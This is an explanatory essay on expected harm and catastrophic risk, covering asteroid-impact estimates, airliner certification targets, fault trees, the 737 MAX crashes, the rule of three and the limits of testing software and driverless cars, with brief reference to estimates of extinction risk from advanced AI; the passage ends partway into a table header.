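# Expected harm and catastrophic risk: what accident rates can and cannot tell us

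## Multiplying probability by harm

Expected harm is a measure of risk, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome of an activity by the harm it would do, then adding up the results. Engineers, insurers and regulators use it to compare very different dangers, such as a machine that injures someone most months and a dam that might fail once in a thousand years. In the debate over advanced AI, meaning AI systems that can match or exceed skilled humans at most tasks, including AI research, writers now use the same method to compare the possibility of human extinction with the familiar dangers of driving or flying.

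If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and would do harms h₁, h₂ and so on, then:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

The unit of expected harm depends on the units of the probability and the harm. TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains that a probability per year multiplied by a loss in euros gives euros per year. If the harm is a number of deaths, the result is in deaths per year.

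Suppose one activity kills exactly 1,000 people every year. The probability is 1, so the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose a second activity has a 1.25 in 10 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected harm is also 1,000 deaths a year, since 0.000000125 × 8,000,000,000 = 1,000. Over a century, the first activity kills 100,000 people, while the second will almost certainly kill nobody but has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of killing everybody. "Expected" is a technical word here, because nobody who understood the second activity would expect 1,000 deaths from it in any year.

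The calculation is attractive partly because it lets a government put a price on prevention. The astronomer Martin Rees told a newspaper it was worth spending a billion dollars a year to reduce the risk from asteroids. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, gives the assumptions behind the figure: an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, a value of several million dollars per life, and a recovery that costs ten years of world output at about 100 trillion dollars a year. At 3 million dollars a life, the loss from one impact is 4,000 trillion dollars. With one impact every 4 million years, the average loss is a billion dollars a year. Doubling the value of a life would raise that average by three quarters.

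### Two meanings of "probability"

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that much of the long quarrel over the meaning of probability arose because two schools used one word for two ideas. They proposed using "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as how often the turbines at a power plant shut down in a year of operation, and keeping "probability" for a degree of belief.

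To show that a degree of belief can be a definite number, Kaplan and Garrick imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and they called that confidence a probability of 0.632. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is expressing the same confidence, even though the race will happen only once.

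A degree of belief depends on what the believer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recalled a case in Los Angeles in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, the man would have said no, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said yes. The expected-harm formula works equally well with a frequency or a degree of belief, so the product alone doesn't show which was used. In the example above, the 1,000 yearly deaths could come from a register, but the 1.25 in 10 million could not, because there are no past cases of the world ending to count.

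### Per year, per trip, per person

A probability of disaster must also be stated for a given period or occasion. Industrial risk assessors usually use one year, as a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer explains in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. NASA's limit for a crewed flight is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, so the yearly risk depends on how many missions fly. If the probability on each occasion is p and never changes, the chance of at least one disaster in n occasions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p when n × p is small. Ten missions at NASA's limit would carry about a 1 in 27 chance of losing at least one crew.

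Confusing a yearly risk with a one-off risk can shift a comparison by orders of magnitude. The MIRI essay cites a 5 to 10 percent risk of human extinction from AI, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, and warns that this is the total for an entire field, not the annual risk of one project. Spread evenly over ten years, 5 percent is about 1 in 200 a year; over fifty years, it is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the danger lies mainly in one event, such as the first time someone builds a system that people cannot control, no yearly rate describes it well.

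An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of activity that produced them. That activity is measured in exposure units, such as flights, flight hours, miles, or years of running one reactor. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. If one vehicle has one fatal accident per million trips averaging 1,000 kilometres, and another has one per 10 million trips averaging 10 kilometres, the second is ten times safer per trip but the first is ten times safer per kilometre. Both figures are correct, and which one is useful depends on whether the danger grows with distance or comes mostly from setting off and arriving.

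Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies from a given cause in a given period. Societal risk concerns how many people might die together, and how often. If an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would kill a lone night guard, the guard's individual risk is 1 in 10,000. If it would kill all 5,000 people in a nearby town, each of them faces that same individual risk, but the expected deaths are 5,000 times higher and the whole town could die at once. The engineer in the MIRI essay notes that companies willing to accept a risk like the guard's treat one like the town's quite differently, with long assessments and several independent layers of protection.

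### Asteroids and air crashes

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published an assessment of the risk from asteroids and comets in *Nature*. Ball reported its most striking result to newspaper readers in *Beware bolts from the blue*, writing that a person was as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash. This sounds absurd, since no asteroid is confirmed to have killed anyone.

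In *The Impact Hazard*, a draft book chapter from the same period, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mostly through dust that darkens the sky and ruins harvests. They estimated that such impacts happen about twice in a million years and assumed that each would kill 1.5 billion people. Multiplying the two gives an average of 3,000 deaths a year, or an annual risk of roughly 1 in 2 million for each of the 5 billion or so people then alive. Including tsunamis from ocean impacts, they put the lifetime risk at about 1 in 20,000. The plausible range was 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000, because nobody knew how large an object had to be to cause worldwide famine.

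Their estimates by size, from before the modern telescope surveys, were as follows.

| Type of event | Diameter of the object | Average deaths per year, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up high in the atmosphere | under 50 m | under 1 |
| Local blast, as at Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 | 50 to 300 m | 20 |
| Regional disaster, impact on land | 300 m to 2 km | 30 |
| Regional disaster, impact at sea | 300 m to 2 km | 300 (very uncertain) |
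| Impact near the threshold of global catastrophe | 2 to 4 km | 3,000 |
| Mass extinction | over 4 km | under 300 |

Each row is one term of the expected-harm sum, and the 2-to-4-kilometre row accounts for more than four fifths of the total. Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the sum.

Chapman (2001), in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, noted that air crashes and impacts have similar yearly death rates on average, but that impacts are much rarer and kill far more people at a time. An airliner crash kills tens or hundreds of people, and the rest of the world can investigate it and improve later aircraft. The impacts that dominate the table occur about half a million years apart, and each would kill more than a billion people and perhaps destroy the institutions that would have learned from it. For this reason, Nugent, Andersen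 and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, warn against letting an average obscure the rare global cases.

Boslough, a physicist who models impacts, calls the yearly average "both flawed and confusing" but continues to use it. The average is still useful because it is fairly easy to estimate and applies to every country alike. Chapman and Morrison also broke it down by asteroid size and found that protection would do most good against large asteroids, which contributed most of the expected deaths and were the easiest to find. In 1998 NASA set out to discover 90 percent of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across.

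By the time of the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), astronomers had found nearly 85 percent of those objects, and none had a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. In the models the Council used, these findings reduced expected deaths from more than 1,000 a year to 91. Discover's *Death by meteorite* gives later lifetime odds of death of about 1 in 700,000, calculated by the astronomer Alan Harris. Surveys have since found about 95 percent of kilometre-scale asteroids, but only about 40 percent of those between 140 metres and a kilometre, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). The fall in risk may be smaller than it looks. Boslough (2024) still gives a figure of about 100 deaths a year, and adds that newer simulations suggest smaller asteroids could cause a global catastrophe.

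Surveys find asteroids without moving them. The Council compared a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which does not change the traffic. Estimates of how often impacts happen have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s. Nugent and colleagues simulated 5 million objects for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to the estimated 22,800 real objects of 140 metres or more, that result gives one impact in about 11,000 years. The probability that an informed person should give to a catastrophic impact this century fell about tenfold, but this was a change in degree of belief, since the long-run frequency of impacts hardly changed.

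The Council listed its figure of 91 asteroid deaths a year in a table with other causes, between shark attacks (3 to 7) and earthquakes (36,000). It cautioned in the notes that the entries differ in kind. The shark figure is extrapolated from reported deaths, while the asteroid figure comes from models. The actual toll from asteroids will be zero in most years and enormous in a very few.

### Keeping the whole curve

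Analysts who want to show how losses are distributed across small and large accidents draw a frequency-severity curve, usually called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the frequency of events that kill at least N people. To build the curve, the analyst sorts the possible accidents by size and adds up their frequencies, starting with the largest accident. Both axes normally use logarithmic scales because the values span many powers of ten.

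The two activities that each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year have very different curves. If the first kills its victims one at a time, F is 1,000 a year at N = 1 and zero from N = 2 onwards. For the second, F is 1.25 in 10 million a year for every N from 1 to 8 billion. Adding up F over every value of N gives the expected deaths per year, which is 1,000 in both cases, so the average can be calculated from the curve, but not the curve from the average. Kaplan and Garrick reproduced a well-known chart of this type from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of American nuclear power plants, which put air crashes and dam failures on the same axes. Regulators can draw an acceptance criterion, a stated limit on how probable a given harm may be, as a line across such a chart.

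Kaplan and Garrick wanted to replace the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. They objected that multiplying equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". For them, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The answers form a list of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, and the risk is the complete list. Because analysts are seldom sure of the frequencies, Kaplan and Garrick also thought a single curve of frequency against consequence was not enough. They proposed a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. An analyst might be 90 percent confident that accidents with 100 or more deaths happen no more than once in 1,000 years, but only 50 percent confident that they happen no more than once in 10,000.

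If one design has more small accidents and another has fewer but larger ones, their risk curves cross, and the curves alone cannot determine which design is safer. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that one can reduce each curve to a single number by deciding how bad each size of loss is, though this loses a great deal of information. Expected deaths is one such number, and using it means treating 1,000 accidents with one death each as exactly as bad as one accident with 1,000 deaths. That may be right, but it is a value judgement, which cannot be derived from accident statistics.

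How much an expected-harm figure can settle depends on three things. The first is whether the probability came from counted events, a model, or a considered guess. The second is how the harm should be counted, especially when everyone could die. The third is what the product of probability and harm implies about whether to go ahead.

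## How airliners came to have a known accident rate

Airliners are among the few dangerous machines whose accident rate comes from counting a very large number of cases. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight accidents were fatal, and 394 people died on board, 241 of them in one crash in India. The industry watches five-year averages because a single accident can change the yearly figures so much. The average was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

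The figures depend on which deaths and flights are counted. Another 35 people died on the ground or in other aircraft in 2025, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), but IATA leaves them out when it calculates the risk to people on board. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, put the rate of fatal accidents in 2025 at 0.11 per million departures, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported, while IATA's figures work out at 0.21. One reason for the difference is that ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026) covers only scheduled flights, whereas IATA also includes charters and repositioning flights.

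A passenger who wants the probability for one particular flight also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate it. The worldwide average is sound for the industry as a whole but a poor estimate for many passengers, because accident rates vary by region and type of aircraft. Over the five years to 2025, airlines registered in Africa had 9.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, about fifty times the rate of 0.18 for those in North Asia. Turboprops had almost four times the rate of jets.

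### The one-in-a-billion target

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether it is safe. The aircraft has no accident record yet, so the agency relies partly on calculation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for manufacturers, limits the probability of each "catastrophic failure condition" to about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is a state that one or more faults put the aircraft in, such as flying in cloud with no working flight instruments. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

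British regulators arrived at the figure while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and the FAA gives their reasoning in an appendix:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the design of aircraft systems, which gave 1 per 10 million flight hours.
3. They assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which left 1 per billion flight hours.

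The target is a round number that regulators chose as a goal, not a rate anyone had observed. Only the starting rate was close to a measurement. Regulators roughly estimated that system faults caused a tenth of accidents, and they adopted the figure of 100 because it was impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness, reaches the same target from a starting rate four times as high. In Vincent's account, there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, so system faults caused about four per 10 million. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do better, so they set the limit at one per 10 million and divided it by 100.

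Suppose that all the aircraft of one type together fly 60 million hours before they retire. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6 percent chance of ever occurring. This fits the FAA's term for such events, "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects one during the working life of the type. But if the type had 100 conditions exactly at the limit, the expected number of crashes would be six.

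Milder failures have looser limits:

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
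| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

This acceptance criterion follows the logic of expected harm, since the permitted probability of a fault falls as the harm it would cause rises. But within the most severe category, the limit is the same for a fault that would kill two people as for one that would kill 500.

The FAA warns that these values are not its goals or expectations for the accident rate. Each value covers a single failure condition, while the observed accident rate covers all causes, including weather and pilot error. Flights averaged 2.2 hours in 2014, based on Boeing figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. At that length, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is about one per 12 million flight hours. By this rough comparison, airliners now have fewer fatal accidents from all causes than the British regulators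 were prepared to allow from system faults alone.

### Fault trees and backup parts

To check a design against the limit, engineers draw a fault tree. They put the disaster at the top and work down through the combinations of faults that could cause it, until they reach parts whose failure rates they can measure. They multiply the probabilities where several independent faults must all happen, and add them where any one fault would be enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

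Take an aircraft that loses its controls if two hydraulic pumps both fail. Each pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is:

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses the same probabilities to explain the appeal of redundancy, or fitting backup parts. Engineers can show by testing that a pump fails once in 10,000 flights. By multiplying that probability by itself, they can then claim that a pair of pumps is 10,000 times more reliable than one, without testing the pair to confirm it.

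Now suppose that both pumps draw on one tank of fluid, which has a 1 in a million chance of leaking dry. A leak alone would cause the disaster, so the tank needs its own branch in the tree. The total becomes 0.00000001 + 0.000001 = 0.00000101, or about 1 in a million. The shared tank makes the disaster about a hundred times more likely than in the first calculation, and a third pump would hardly help. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes several supposedly independent parts fail together.

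Airliners have had several failures in which one cause affected all the parts meant to back each other up. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after it had glided down out of the cloud. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. Maintenance errors can have the same effect. One endangered all the engines of a Lockheed L-1011 in flight, because the same staff had refitted the oil lines on each engine without the seals that prevent leaks.

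A backup can also fail long before anyone needs it. The FAA gives the example of a hidden fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present at any moment. To keep the combined risk within one in a billion per flight hour, the part being backed up must fail no more than once in a million flight hours. If that part fails ten times as often, the hidden fault must be ten times rarer. Engineers can make it rarer by shortening the time it can go unnoticed, which is one way a fault tree determines how often mechanics inspect a part.

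Extra parts add hazards of their own. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, but whose engines each fail on one flight in ten. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of an explosion on a flight is about 2 percent, and the chance that both engines stop without exploding is 0.8 percent, for a total of 2.8 percent. With four engines, a complete loss of power almost never happens, but twice as many engines can explode, so the total rises to 3.9 percent. Boeing has argued, using far smaller probabilities, that its 777 is safer with two engines than it would be with four.

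### What the FAA leaves out of the calculation

To deal with the problem of independence, the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A part whose loss alone would bring down the aircraft violates this rule even if it fails only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, including one for failures so implausible that "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" they would not happen. The industry had used almost the same words to dismiss the possibility of a DC-10 losing all three hydraulic systems, which happened in 1989.

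The FAA counts gusts, lightning, bird strikes and icy runways as external events that a manufacturer may have to consider, but the calculation excludes sabotage and other deliberate acts. An attacker can choose to strike when the backup is out of order.

Escape slides and emergency lighting are exempt for a different reason. They matter only in an evacuation, and evacuations vary so much that the FAA has found no meaningful probability to assign. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The agency also does not think anyone can yet estimate the probability that a pilot or mechanic will make a mistake. Manufacturers must show that a crew would notice a fault and have time to deal with it, and the analysis may then assume that the crew succeeds.

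The FAA regards calculated failure probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgment. Data on how often components fail are seldom precise, so a result of up to three in a billion can still meet the limit of one in a billion. But a result within the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Why the record is so good

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that tests and models cannot establish reliability on this scale. He finds it puzzling that airliners still turn out about as reliable as the calculations predict. Testing one part directly would take more than 114,000 years, so engineers multiply the results of shorter tests, each of which only imitates real service. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, testers run it at full power and fire freshly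 killed birds into it from a cannon. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and at what speed. Differences between tests and real service do little harm in most engineering, but they matter a great deal when the claim is that a failure should happen only once in a billion hours.

Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the difficulty grows with the reliability required. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers need to foresee the conditions it will meet in that time. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also foresee conditions that are ten times rarer. For one failure in a billion hours, the outcome is likely to depend on a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to test.

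Downer argues that the FAA's real evidence about a new airliner is the record of earlier ones. Manufacturers change the design very slowly. They waited to adopt computer-controlled flight and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large savings in weight and fuel. Thousands of near-identical airliners then fly for much of every day, long enough to develop rare faults that no laboratory would have produced. By the end of 2014, Western-built jets had flown 1.26 billion hours. When airliners crash, investigators trace the causes, sometimes after searching the ocean floor for years, and manufacturers correct the design. After two de Havilland Comets were lost in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had cracked the metal at the corners of the rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had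 rounded windows since.

These habits depend on one another. Many of the lessons are about small details, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, and they help only if the next aircraft has the same rivets. A manufacturer that switched to a radically new shape would lose much of this knowledge. Downer concludes in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that the practices behind the airliner record are much harder to apply to other technologies than people think.

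This account has weak points. The industry does not learn from every crash, since IATA found that states had properly completed only 63 percent of the investigations due for accidents in 2019–2023. In Africa, where the accident rate is highest, the figure was 19 percent. It is also hard to say what counts as a small change. Downer acknowledges that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as radical. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives some of the credit for the long fall in accidents to the new technology that arrives with each generation of aircraft, alongside continuous small improvements. That is compatible with this account if new technology makes flying safer once it has matured somewhere else, but then the argument depends heavily on how much maturing is enough.

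Downer's main contrast with conventional airliners is Concorde. To cruise at more than twice their speed, it needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, a higher cruising altitude and a nose that tilted so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They flew from 1976 without a fatal accident until July 2000, when one operated by Air France crashed on take-off from Paris. By the time Concorde was retired in 2003, it had made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, a rate of 20 per million flights, compared with about 0.2 per million for airliners today. This comparison is unfair to Concorde because today's aircraft have had another generation of improvement, but Downer judges Concorde to have been about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

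With only one crash, standard statistics would allow Concorde a true accident rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million, and at the safe end of that range it would look fairly ordinary. Downer's argument is stronger as a point about what can be known. The regulators who derived the one-in-a-billion target applied it to Concorde, but the aircraft never flew enough for anyone to find out whether they were right. Boeing and Airbus types that sell in the thousands do fly enough for that.

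Defenders of the calculations can reply that Downer is criticizing a claim that regulators don't make. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era values because decades of service have shown that they give acceptable results when combined with fail-safe design, the principle that any single part may fail without causing disaster. Vincent describes the process as a set of qualitative methods supported by numbers. Engineers turned to probability in the 1960s because automatic landing systems had too many connections for anyone to judge their safety by inspection. Engineers who build a fault tree have to look for the shared tank, and they will find it even if their failure rates are wrong by a factor of ten.

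This is a good defence of the calculation as a way of designing aircraft. But it uses the service record as evidence that the method works, which supports most of Downer's account of where the known accident rate comes from. Vincent adds that no systematic process checks, over the whole life of an aircraft type, whether the assumptions behind its safety assessment were true.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

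One such assumption failed on the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time.

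Boeing's engineers rated a mistaken activation of MCAS as no worse than "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. The FAA's rule allows a single fault to cause a major failure condition but not a catastrophic one, so a catastrophic rating would have excluded a design that relied on one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a false sensor reading together with the other alarms it would set off. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

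On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS after take-off from Jakarta. The crew tried to counteract the software, but the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive to remind pilots how to switch off the motor that moved the tail, and allowed the fleet to keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

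In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed the software, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, which they took to be 30 to 45 years. At roughly 190 people per aircraft, that is nearly 3,000 deaths. The estimated crash rate was also far above the certification limit of one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, 15 crashes would take 15 billion flight hours, about twelve times as many as all Western-built jets had flown by the end of 2014.

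The FAA still had reasons not to ground the aircraft. The forecast of 15 crashes covered decades of flying without a fix, and Boeing expected to have new software within months. If the crashes were spread evenly over the life of the fleet, the chance of one in any four-month period would be about 10 to 15 percent. In the winter of 2018 the chance should have been much lower, because Boeing had delivered only a few hundred of the thousands of aircraft it expected to sell. The agency could weigh that risk against the large and certain cost of grounding a new airliner worldwide.

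Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, just over four months after the Lion Air crash, and killed 157 people. Its sensor had also failed. The pilots switched off the tail motor, as the directive advised, but at that speed they could not move the tail by hand. When the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, after most other countries had.

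A second crash so soon could have been bad luck, since events with a probability of a few percent do happen, but the estimate also depended on a guess about pilots. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. FAA guidance held that nobody could reliably quantify crew error, and this figure rested only on Boeing's original assumption. If the true number was about 50 in 100, the risk was about 50 times what the agency believed.

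DeFazio said that the FAA had "rolled the dice" with the public's safety. Regulators accept some risk whenever they let an aircraft with a known fault fly until its next repair, and grounding every such aircraft would stop air travel. The MAX was unusual because the calculated risk was so large and so much of it depended on a number that no one had tested. Passengers could not weigh the risk themselves, because the committee did not publish the estimate until December 2019.

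The MAX also exposes a difficulty in Downer's account. Its long family history was a reason to trust it, and Boeing presented it as a modest update that experienced 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. Downer observes that no regulator can precisely define a "light modification", and he believes the safety record depends on manufacturers' managers being willing to forgo profitable changes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Downer read this as a sign that Boeing was losing the culture behind its safety record. If so, the known accident rate comes from an industry that has since changed, and it may take years of flying before the rate reflects that change.

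The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors. Congress also told the FAA to make manufacturers document certain failures and the time pilots would need to respond to them, and the agency included this requirement in its 2024 circular. The circular still allows manufacturers to assume in their analyses that the crew will succeed, provided the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

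## What a record without accidents proves

Concorde had a fatal accident rate of zero for 24 years, until its crash in July 2000. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because so few Concordes were flying.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an activity has the same unknown probability p of an accident on each of n independent trials. The chance of completing all n trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how dangerous the activity could be despite a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would leave only a 5 percent chance of such luck:

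(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate at 3/n after n trials without an accident. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no accidents in 300 trials would be less than 5 percent.

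Concorde made at most about 90,000 flights in total, counting both British Airways and Air France. Even if all of them had been safe, the record could not have ruled out a rate of 1 fatal accident in 30,000 flights, nearly 190 times the recent rate for airliners.

For the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would take about 342,000 years to log those hours, and a thousand machines would take about 342 years.

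The rule also holds only if future conditions resemble those of the trials. Downer mentions the US infantry's rifles, whose reliability figures lost much of their value when soldiers used the rifles in Vietnam's humid climate.

### Software and the limits of testing

Software does not wear out. A flaw is there from the first day and causes a failure only when a particular combination of inputs occurs, so a long period without failures may mean that the program is sound or that the combination has not come up yet. In 1993 two pairs of researchers asked how much testing it would take to tell the difference.

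Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A program exactly at that limit would average 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running ten copies at once would wait, on average, about 114,000 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

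The two NASA engineers then looked for shortcuts. One was to measure how much a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and to project that trend forward. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers fixed its first bug and on only 0.08 percent after they fixed its sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Programmers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and those that rarely cause failures later. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

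Another shortcut is to use redundancy, as engineers do with backup pumps. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

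Testing cannot easily rule out these joint failures either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were a thousand times higher, once in 10 million hours, testers could still run the system for a century, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

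Speeding up the tests helps with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one new input a day, and able to process each test in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so speeding up their tests saves much less time. Computers have become far faster since Butler and Finelli wrote, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) Littlewood and Strigini agree that much longer simulated tests are now feasible. The main doubt is then about the simulator and the program that checks each answer.

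Aviation regulators dealt with this difficulty by leaving software errors out of the one-in-a-billion calculation and requiring good development practices instead. In Littlewood and Strigini's summary of this policy, the target cannot be proven, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They later acknowledged that some people called this a caricature. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add protection that did not depend on it.

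### What a prior belief can add

The rule of three gives a range of rates compatible with the record, but it does not give the probability that the system will survive its next thousand hours. For that, one needs a prior belief, meaning how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who knows nothing and treats every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer should give the following probability to another t hours without one:

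t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure supports only even odds of another thousand. The same record supports 99 percent confidence that the next 10 hours will be free of failures, but only about a one in a million chance that the next billion hours will be.

An observer who is more confident before a test will be more confident after it, but the test itself may add little to that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would need to believe in advance to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start by giving it a 46 percent chance, so the test added 4 percentage points. In another, the observer had to start at 49.9 percent, so the test added a tenth of a point.

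Starting with a strong belief is legitimate when separate evidence supports it. A bridge engineer can be confident in a beam made much stronger than its expected load requires, and a manufacturer can be confident in a proven machine after changing one part and testing that part. The FAA can similarly draw confidence in a new airliner from the long record of earlier ones. These arguments are weaker for software because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output, and nobody has a measure of how similar two programs are.

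A developer might instead point to a method that has always worked. If a method has produced n successful systems and no failures, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Ten successes give 11/12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance that the next system misses its target. To reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need 998 successes, all on similar projects.

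Some programs may be simple enough to contain no relevant fault. If an engineer has good grounds for being 90 percent sure that a program has none, its chance of running for a billion hours without a software failure is at least 90 percent, however short the test was. Littlewood and Strigini came to put more weight on this kind of argument. Its weakness is a lack of data. Engineers prove mathematically that programs have certain properties, but in 2011 nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

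### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are easier to assess than flight software because the human drivers they replace crash so often. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American drivers were then having 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. Stronger claims required much more driving:

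| What the miles should show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed, counting deaths | Miles needed, counting injuries |
|---|---|---|
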